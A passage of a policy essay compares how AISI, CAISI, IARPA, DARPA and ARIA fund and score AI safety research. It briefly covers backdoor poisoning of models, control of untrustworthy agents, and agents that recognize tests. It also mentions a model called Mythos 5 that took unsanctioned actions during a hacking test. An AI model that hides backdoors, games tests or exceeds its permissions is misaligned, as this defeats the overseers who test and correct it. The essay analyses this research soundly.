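The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* asks applicants to address one of two challenges. The first is to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, which safety researchers call control. The second is to design AI systems that don't try to, which is alignment in the narrow sense. Neither challenge has a numerical target. IARPA told HIATUS applicants which error rates to reach by the end of each phase, whereas applicants to the Alignment Project have to explain what would count as progress. A grant agreement may still contain milestones,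 but meeting them doesn't show how one project compares with another.

The fund could not use a common test, because the winning projects come from mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, and no score can rank a theorem against an experiment on human judgment. It relies on experts instead. Its advisory board includes the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, both winners of the Turing Award, and Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board.

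Goldwasser's own 2022 proof that some backdoors escape every efficient detector is a good argument for this approach. It would not have scored on TrojAI's leaderboard, because a proof doesn't detect anything, but a buyer learns more about the limits of detection from it than from another good score. A funder that pays only for better scores is unlikely to get this kind of result.

In a small field, the people best able to judge proposals often have ties to the applicants. One of the grants went to LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded. The fund may well have kept Bengio out of that decision, and LawZero may have deserved the money, but the fund still needs strict rules on conflicts of interest. A hidden test makes such ties matter less once a program is running, although an IARPA manager also has to use judgment to pick the first teams.

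Funding many small projects makes sense when nobody knows which approach will work. If each project independently has a 5% chance of producing something important, 60 projects have a 95% chance of at least one success, compared with 23% for a program of five teams. Larger teams might have better odds, and several projects might fail for the same reason, so the real difference is probably smaller. Deciding afterward which of the 60 deserves more money is harder, and AISI may struggle to do it if nobody has a measure of success.

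It could look for results that other groups reproduce or build on, though this takes years. It could also give some grants for inventing the missing tests.

Canada's AI Safety Institute also backs the fund, so it supports outside research through a scheme run by another country. It has its own research budget too. The Canadian government launched the institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years and divided its research into two streams. In one, researchers propose projects through CIFAR, a Canadian research organization. In the other, the National Research Council carries out projects the government chooses. The second stream is closer to IARPA in how it picks problems, but a government laboratory does the work.

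### The American center and its changing mission

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the agency that led TrojAI's evaluation. The Biden administration created CAISI as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it and told it to focus on national security risks, such as hacking and biological weapons, and on evaluating foreign AI systems. He also made it industry's main government contact for testing. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes this role.

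CAISI works through voluntary agreements. It signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements let the government evaluate models before their public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and they also cover research. CAISI can test the models in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

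A month later, the White House gave the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, the authority to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", even though CAISI had the agreements with companies. This matters for research because the NSA, unlike CAISI's parent agency, does not routinely publish its methods.

CAISI started with much less money than AISI. Congress allowed the institute that became CAISI up to $10 million in the 2024 budget. If five companies each released four major models a year, that budget would come to $500,000 per model, with nothing left for research or standards. An institute with so little money can do little more than run existing tests, and would benefit a great deal if another agency paid for new ones.

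### Five points of comparison

| | AI safety institutes | IARPA's usual program |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of problems | Staff follow new models and ministers' concerns; grant applicants propose their own topics | A program manager picks one problem and defends it before any team starts |
| Independence from companies | Institutes need consent to test unreleased models, and AISI's fund takes companies' money | Evaluators who build their own test models need no consent |
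| Speed | Testing a new model can begin before its release | Research takes three to five years |
| Open-ended work | Staff and grantees can study questions that have no score | One metric can come later, but most need targets at the start |
| Political change | Governments have changed institutes' names, missions and access | New leaders can change which programs start |

AI safety institutes are well placed to notice new problems because they see the newest models early. AISI's hacking test exposed Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions without anyone having to propose a multiyear program first. IARPA's process works better once somebody has noticed a problem and can describe it precisely.

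An institute's closeness to government also makes it easy for ministers to interrupt it. On November 29, 2026, AISI warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though AISI was highly uncertain. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The government also announced that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and offered its help to AI companies and other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

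No IARPA program could have advised a prime minister that quickly, but every such request takes experts away from research. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. A testing body can discover these limitations during its normal work, but finding better methods may take years and require people who don't also have to write standards for a summit.

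AISI is faster than IARPA at both testing and funding research. AISI's Alignment Project made its first awards about half a year after its launch, while IARPA's TrojAI took at least a year to go from announcement to the start of work. Part of that delay was useful because evaluators need time to prepare hidden tests and firm targets. The Alignment Project could skip that step because its grantees do not compete on a shared test.

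The institutes depend on companies' goodwill, which weakens their independence. AISI tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies contribute to the Alignment Project. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the project's £27 million. The grants are probably too small to influence either a company with billions in revenue or an institute funded mainly by taxes. Companies can exert more pressure through access, because AISI could replace £5.6 million far more easily than early access to OpenAI's next model. The British government is also asking AISI to help companies evaluate their models while AISI examines those companies on the public's behalf, which could make its staff reluctant to publish an embarrassing result.

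### Are institutes more fragile than IARPA?

The US institute lost its original name and mission within five months of a change of president. The UK's AISI dropped "Safety" from its name in February 2025, and the White House interrupted its access to American models in 2026. These events suggest that safety institutes are subject to the priorities of whichever politicians are in power.

But the institutes themselves have lasted. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, founded AISI, and Burnham, a Labour prime minister, credited him with it, called it a "global asset" and increased its budget. In the United States, CAISI kept its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI under revised terms and signed three more. Both governments found that they wanted an organization that could test frontier models, whatever they called the work.

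IARPA has a longer record, having operated since 2007 under four presidents. But the overhaul of its parent office and its own turn toward faster, more applied work make its position in 2026 less secure than that record suggests. The government departments around AISI have changed too. AISI's website still places it in the Department of Science, Innovation, and Technology, although Britain now has a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

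The case for calling institutes unusually fragile rests more on governments redirecting them than on governments closing them, but governments redirect IARPA too. Advocates of safety research should therefore worry more about which commitments will last than about which body will survive. TrojAI began under Trump and continued throughout Biden's term, which shows that a program can outlast the administration that started it. Still, the HIATUS contract guaranteed only its first 18 months, so IARPA's usual terms offer performers limited protection if priorities change. A legislature that wanted more stable safety research could commit money for a whole program in advance, while letting the program manager move it from weak teams to strong ones.

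The UK's AISI faces a political risk that IARPA largely avoids, because many of the models it tests belong to US companies. Even unanimous support from British voters and ministers may not get AISI access to a model that the US government wants to withhold.

### An institute as the evaluator

IARPA and the institutes each have something that the other lacks. IARPA knows how to pay several teams to solve a hard problem, but TrojAI had no access to closed frontier models and no publicly known user for its detectors. Institutes have some access and an obvious use for better tools, but not enough staff to invent all of them. NIST's role in TrojAI suggests how they could work together:

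1. A research agency pays outside teams to write software that looks for hidden objectives in AI models.
2. The institute builds the hidden test, using models with planted flaws like those in AISI's auditing game.
3. The teams send in their software, and the institute runs it on the test models and publishes the scores.
4. With a developer's permission, the institute also runs the best software on a current commercial model.
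5. The institute adds any software that works to the tests it runs on each new model.

The fourth step would give researchers evidence that TrojAI could not. The teams would not need to see the company's weights, because the institute would run their software for them, as NIST did. A developer might accept that more readily than sending a valuable model to a dozen universities. The institute could prevent the software from copying the weights by isolating it, as NIST did, and inspecting everything that leaves the computer. Current agreements might not cover outside teams' software, so the agency and the institute would have to negotiate this before the program began.

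The last step gives the program a customer that tests new models all year and has staff to maintain the software. Foreign governments might also trust an institute's findings more than an intelligence agency's.

If a similar program needed about three dozen evaluators, as TrojAI did, and needed them full time, it would occupy as much as a third of AISI's technical experts, probably just when ministers wanted them to test the next model. The research agency should therefore pay for additional staff. If it spent about a quarter of its money on testing, as IARPA does, a £40 million program would provide about £10 million for evaluation.

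In the United States, CAISI is the natural partner because it already has agreements with five leading developers and is part of the agency that built TrojAI's test system. It would need a guarantee that it could publish the scores of methods tested on a company's model, including bad scores. Otherwise the company could control the evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's report.

An institute that develops its own methods would also have a conflict of interest. If AISI's researchers had written a detector, they would have a reason to prefer a test on which it did well. To avoid this, the institute could keep its staff out of the competition or have another country's institute build and score the test.

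## ARPA-style agencies for AI safety

The research agency in such a partnership need not be IARPA. The US government founded the first agency of this type, ARPA, in 1958 and later renamed it DARPA. IARPA followed in 2007, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in 2023. All three hire program managers for limited terms and give them budgets to fund outside teams.

DARPA and IARPA both assess new programs using Heilmeier's questions, but IARPA's programs are more alike because they normally use hidden tests and a separate evaluation team. DARPA's managers have used many formats, from a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2004 to the one-year university projects of its newest AI program. A government creating "an ARPA for AI safety" would therefore still have to decide how strictly to test the results.

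### Three conditions for the ARPA model

In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney (2019) describe the core of the ARPA model as a flexible organization whose program managers have the authority to design programs and to choose and manage projects. They argue that the model suits mission-oriented research on early-stage technology in an inefficient innovation system.

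A mission is easier to set than a metric, because a manager can pursue it before anyone knows how to measure progress. But it needs a clear endpoint and a recipient for the work. "Find backdoors in the models the government buys" meets both requirements, whereas an agency told to "make AI safe" could not say when the work was finished or who should receive it.

Azoulay and colleagues describe a technology's stage by its position on an S-curve, where performance rises slowly at first, then quickly, and finally levels off. The ARPA model suits the slow early stage, and much of AI safety is still at that stage. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, observes in *Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025) that interpretability researchers do not agree on which methods will work. But AI models themselves are on the steep part of their curve, so progress in AI can overtake a safety method that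 is still early in its development.

The innovation system is inefficient if good ideas go undeveloped because the people who have them lack money, equipment or partners. University researchers can spend years on a risky idea but rarely have frontier models or enough computing power. AI companies have both, but they have to meet release schedules.

Safety problems meet these conditions to different degrees. Technology for verifying how other companies or countries use their AI chips probably fits best, since it has a clear purpose, hardly any researchers and no obvious buyers. Interpretability fits fairly well, although leading developers have their own interpretability teams. Tools that stop an AI agent from misusing a customer's files fit worst, because companies that sell agents need such tools to win customers.

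### What DARPA has tried

DARPA's closest counterpart to TrojAI was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), announced in 2019. It aimed to develop defenses against adversarial examples from many kinds of attack, including ones the defenders had not seen. Its researchers built Armory, a shared testbed for running attacks against defenses, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in real places. They also published a set of deliberately weak defenses for people to practice attacking.

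GARD produced good tools for measuring adversarial robustness but no general way to achieve it. The US government again listed adversarial robustness as a research priority in 2025. Similarly, TrojAI's datasets outlasted most of its detectors.

DARPA's Explainable AI program, which ran from 2017 to 2021, is more relevant to problems without an answer key. DARPA had to decide what makes an explanation good, the question that HIATUS left open at its start. Its teams tested explanations on people, measuring for example whether users performed a task better or could predict what the AI system would do. In a retrospective on the program, Gunning and colleagues (2021) reported that users preferred systems that explained themselves. They also reported that explanations improved users' performance only if the task was hard enough for help to matter, which DARPA would have missed if it had measured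 only satisfaction.

A newer program, CLARA, combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software derives conclusions from explicit rules. According to Granted AI, a vendor that covers grant opportunities, some teams develop ways to combine the two, while others build the validated tools into a shared software library. Awards are up to $2 million over 24 months. DARPA set a proposal deadline of April 10, 2026, and aimed to make the awards by June 9. CLARA's teams will need until about 2028 to finish, so the program has no final results yet.

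### AI Forge, the answer to the AI Action Plan

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for a program led by DARPA, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF), to advance AI interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. The three agencies responded with AI Forge, which pays universities to work on problems that matter to national security.

They chose the problems with the help of likely users. In January 2026, eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies met to agree on a list. The resulting guide, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), came out in June, and DARPA plans to update it every six months. These are some of its challenges:

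- When an AI system fails only after a long series of interactions, find the cause without access to the model's internals.
- Build a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an AI agent can do, in which only high-stakes actions have to wait for approval.
- Design tests that predict how an agent will perform in real use, even though agents may learn to recognize tests.
- Keep a record of where every part of an AI system came from, including parts that other AI systems wrote.

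DARPA uses "control" to mean any technique that makes an AI system reliably do what people intend, which is broader than safety researchers' usual meaning. The sandbox challenge also fits the narrower meaning, since DARPA tells researchers to assume the agent may not be trustworthy.

DARPA states its challenges without numerical targets. In the guide, it asks for rigorous interpretability benchmarks but leaves researchers to devise them, which is sensible when the field has no accepted measure. However, two teams working on the same challenge may then produce results that nobody can compare.

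GovSignals runs the program's online platform, and its *About AI Forge* describes the selection process. Each university may submit one abstract of up to five pages on one challenge. A governing council invites the best applicants to a pitch day and then picks the winners, who get 12 months and, in the first cycle, up to $1.5 million. DARPA's program manager had earlier advertised projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, according to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (Marge, 2026). The lead researcher must commit at least 20% of their time.

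IARPA is one of AI Forge's government sponsors, but the program's published process doesn't include the most distinctive parts of IARPA's method, hidden tests and a separate evaluation team. Instead, each team demonstrates its results to the governing council at the end of its project, so the council would be judging projects it had chosen itself. CAISI could fill this gap, for example by testing each team's method on a model the team had never seen.

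The program drew nearly 130 responses to DARPA's first request for information. But in late August 2026, 13 months after the Action Plan, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. Setting up the program has taken longer than any of its one-year projects will run, and the first results will probably arrive in the second half of 2027 at the earliest.

### ARIA's bet on mathematical proof

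ARIA's Safeguarded AI program began with a technical idea that its program manager (ARIA's term is "programme director") believed in, and without a test on which teams could compete. The manager, David Dalrymple, was also the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which set out the approach. ARIA gave the program £59 million, enough for about 130 grants of the average size awarded by the UK's Alignment Project.

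The original plan called for teams to develop mathematical languages and software in which people, and later AI systems, could write world models, safety specifications and proofs. A computer would check each proof. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams were to produce a single definition of these languages, about as long as a dissertation. Other teams would build AI that used the tools, apply the tools to real systems, and study how society should govern them.

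In late 2025, ARIA dropped the part of the plan that would have built specialized AI systems to use the tools. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes this to the speed of progress in frontier AI. General-purpose models were becoming able to do the work themselves, so the program could do more good by giving them better tools. The revised plan, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, cites the example of Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilding a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would have taken a human engineer an estimated two to 17 weeks.

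In April 2026, Dalrymple handed the program to Nora Ammann after almost three years (ARIA, 2026). ARIA considers fixed terms useful because they force managers to cut projects that aren't working. Under Ammann, the program is moving toward applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The program now aims to have large numbers of AI agents model and verify critical systems, which could include the software that runs a power station.

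The decision to stop building specialized AI looks right. A program with a fixed target for that AI might have spent two more years reaching it and still produced something worse than a commercial model. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts* presents such "bold revisions" as a strength, and Azoulay and colleagues, who argue for strong managers, would expect them.

But the program's purpose has changed as well as its methods. The original plan was to make powerful AI systems safe by proving things about their behavior. Proving that AI-written code for a power station is correct makes the power station safer, but it doesn't show whether the AI that wrote the code has a hidden aim. ARIA says its vision is unchanged. An outsider can't easily tell whether the program has found a better way to reach its original goal or settled for an easier goal, because it never had a target that would distinguish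 the two.

Safeguarded AI could add such a target now without giving up its flexibility. ARIA could publish a set of real software components and track how many its tools can verify each year, and at what cost. It could also pay attackers to break the verified systems. Every successful attack would expose either a flaw in the tools or something the world model left out.

### Proposals for new programs

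Banerjee and Aarne want agencies such as DARPA and IARPA to hire three program managers, each to work on a different problem. One would lead their proposed successor to TrojAI, which would use red teams and blue teams. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers planted backdoors in models of up to 13 billion parameters with just 250 malicious documents. Keeping 250 documents out of a huge training set is hard, so they also want research on removing backdoors that nobody has found.

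The second manager would develop secure computer systems for training and running frontier models. The third would develop ways to get useful work from AI models that may be untrustworthy, for instance by giving a model only the information it needs or requiring several independent models to agree before a high-stakes action. The TrojAI successor is the easiest of the three to score and has the clearest need for IARPA's kind of evaluation.

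Two papers published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, propose different institutions. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) recommends a research consortium led by DARPA and NSF, together with small, fast grants. A fellowship costing about $40 million a year, including its grant budget, would support young researchers and hire others for fixed terms to award the grants. Kraprayoon reports that more than 10% of projects in an earlier NSF fast-grant scheme led to transformative results. DARPA and IARPA would run the more ambitious programs. This division of labor is sensible because a small grant can show whether a question is worth a larger program.

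The other paper, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, would expand CAISI into a national center with 80 to 150 technical staff. The center would be a larger safety institute rather than another ARPA. It would test models for catastrophic risks, warn the president about emergencies, and conduct and fund research on alignment and control. It would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, compared with CAISI's $10 million in mid-2025.

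The Institute for Progress has focused on verification. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies or countries may one day agree to limit dangerous kinds of AI research, and will then need a way to check each other's compliance. A verifier might measure a data center's power use to tell whether it is training or running a model, or rerun a small random sample of its computations. These methods are immature, and by one optimistic count barely 50 people worldwide work on them.

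Fist and colleagues want DARPA to build working prototypes and NSF to fund the underlying science. They cite Project Vela, in which ARPA developed ways to check whether the Soviet Union was obeying the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. Vela is a good precedent because the government was the customer and knew what it needed to detect. But there is no AI treaty to verify yet, so a DARPA manager would have to guess which limits future negotiators will want to check.

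Fist and colleagues also suggest a contest in which each team runs a small computing cluster under a mock agreement. Teams would win prizes for breaking the agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken it. The organizers would have ground truth because they could record what each cluster was doing. Foreign intelligence services would be stronger opponents than the contestants, as Fist and colleagues acknowledge, so a verification method that survived the contest might still fail in practice.

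The think tank also favors prizes for problems with a clear goal, because the government pays only for success, which shifts the risk to the researchers. A team with a 20% chance of winning a $2 million prize can expect to win $400,000 on average, so it would probably turn down research that cost $1 million. Prizes therefore suit cheap research or rich competitors, while a university group with an expensive idea needs money in advance, which IARPA provides.

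For open-ended work, the Institute for Progress proposed "X-Labs", independent research institutions with block grants of $10–50 million a year. An ordinary grant from the US National Institutes of Health provides about $600,000 in total over three to five years. Some X-Labs would build a particular tool or dataset, while others would back a group of people free to choose their own questions. An X-Lab could pursue an interpretability method for a decade without being scored on its progress. The funder would have little way to tell if the lab drifted, so it should at least have outsiders try to reproduce the main results.

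### How much the government has taken up

The X-Labs idea has made the most progress. According to Fist and colleagues, NSF has allocated $1.5 billion over the next decade to an initiative of that name. That averages $150 million a year, enough for three labs at the top of the proposed range or 15 at the bottom. But the initiative covers science in general, and nobody has reserved a share for AI safety.

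AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF developed together, connects universities with AI companies. It closely resembles the consortium that Kraprayoon recommended in a June 2025 paper, a month before the Action Plan called for it. The paper did not necessarily influence the plan, since others were making similar suggestions.

The larger national center has not fared as well. Members of both parties introduced House and Senate bills to establish CAISI in law, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but such bills don't themselves provide money. In August 2026, Fist and colleagues were still asking Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. IARPA has not announced a successor to TrojAI. AI Forge overlaps with some of Banerjee and Aarne's ideas, particularly on control, but its one-year university projects are a poor substitute for a multiyear contest between red and blue teams.

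### Can a government hire the people and get the computing power?

AI companies pay far more than governments, which makes it hard for governments to hire people who understand frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using special hiring powers, the higher pay scales for senior scientists, and retention bonuses. Pay matters less for an ARPA-style agency than for a national center, because the agency needs only a few managers and the organizations it funds can set their own salaries. A manager also directs tens of millions of dollars of research, which few jobs in industry offer.

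Banerjee and Aarne propose opening an office in the San Francisco Bay Area and letting managers work one or two days a week to make the job easier to accept. They also suggest that company researchers spend six to 12 months on government projects while keeping their ties to industry. These measures would bring in people who know how companies train models, but would create serious conflicts of interest. A part-time manager who worked for an AI developer would have to stay out of decisions about that developer and its rivals, which might leave the manager little to decide. Part-time experts would be safer as advisers or red-team members than as officials who choose and cut teams.

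Computing power is expensive but often less of an obstacle than it seems. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that a cluster for evaluating frontier models would need 128 to 512 advanced chips, while Meta used 16,000 to train the largest version of Llama 3.1. An agency can therefore afford to study existing models even if it can't train its own. AI Forge pays for cloud computing and model use separately from the $1.5 million, so teams don't have to cut staff to cover them. Verification research is harder to do through the cloud because teams need to open up and tamper with the hardware, and a single rack of top AI hardware can cost more than $3 million.

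Funding does not give an agency access to a closed model's weights, however. Under Kraprayoon's plan, companies would contribute models and computing credits in return for early access to results and the right to use them commercially. AI Forge instead expects teams to release their work under open-source licenses, which is better for the public but gives companies less reason to share something valuable. The agency would also need to protect any weights it received. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a national center could not host closed models without a computing cluster secure against foreign governments.

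### Would public money duplicate company research?

Kraprayoon argues that companies fix failures that customers notice, such as a chatbot that gives bad advice, but invest less in costly basic research and in defenses against foreign governments. They also invest less in preventing dangers that arise when many companies' AI agents interact, because no single company would be blamed. DARPA similarly describes its challenges as lacking an immediate commercial payoff.

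That argument is more convincing for some of AI Forge's challenges than for others. A buyer needs a way to investigate a failure without seeing inside the model, and the seller has little reason to supply one. But every company that sells agents already has to stop them from taking unwanted actions, so public research on steering agents while they work may well duplicate companies' private work. The eight companies that helped choose the challenges know which ones they already work on but have little reason to disclose this.

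Some duplication of companies' private research is worthwhile. A public method that repeats a company's secret one lets outsiders check the company's claims and gives smaller developers something to use. A program manager should still ask each applicant what the project would add if a leading company had already solved the problem privately. An independent way to check the company's claims is a good answer, but a slightly better method is not, since the company will probably have improved its own by the time the project ends.

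### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Research on making AI reliable can also make it more useful, and so speed up the development that worries safety researchers. NSF official Erwin Gianchandani said that AI Forge "will propel advancements in AI capabilities". One of the program's interpretability challenges aims to advance AI systems that plan and carry out scientific research. It focuses on checking their results, but better checking would also help developers train them.

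The overlap between safety and capabilities research is hard to avoid, because nobody will adopt a safety method that makes AI useless. For example, a model that signals when it needs help is both safer and more valuable. Giving every team the same model, as TrojAI did for its repairs, at least keeps teams from scoring well just by building a more capable system. Before a program starts, its manager could also ask whether AI companies would pay for the same result to improve their products.

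Verification technology largely avoids this problem, because measuring a data center's power use does not make its models more capable. But foreign governments may distrust verification tools that the US government helped to develop, as Fist and colleagues acknowledge. They accept this for the sake of speed, but the tools cannot verify anything if the other side refuses to install them. Publishing the designs and letting foreign experts try to break the prototypes would help.

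### Five organizations compared

AI Forge and Safeguarded AI, the two programs that give managers the most freedom over goals and measures, also have the weakest arrangements for outside scoring. The ARPA model does not require this combination. DARPA or ARIA could hire a separate evaluation team for a program whose targets were still changing.

| | Who picks the problems | Who scores the work | Who uses the results | Term | Openness |
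|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IARPA | A program manager, with the director's approval | A separate test and evaluation team | Intelligence agencies | Usually three to five years | TrojAI released its data and scores; agencies may keep their own use secret |
| DARPA | Usually a program manager; agencies and companies helped choose AI Forge's challenges | Varies; AI Forge's teams report to its governing council | Armed forces, other agencies and companies | 12 months for AI Forge projects, up to 24 for CLARA | Both programs call for open-source software |
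| ARIA | A program manager | Mostly the manager's judgment; computers can check proofs | Cybersecurity and microelectronics are the likely first users | Fixed terms for managers; the first led Safeguarded AI for almost three years | The toolkit is open source |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its staff and ministers; grant applicants propose their own projects | Its staff test models; experts judge grant proposals | Ministers, AI companies and other researchers | Permanent staff; fixed-term grants | Publishes research, but depends on companies for early access |
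| US CAISI | Its staff, within a mission set by the commerce secretary | Its own staff | Government agencies and AI companies | Permanent staff; voluntary agreements with companies | Publishes some evaluations and can run others in classified settings |
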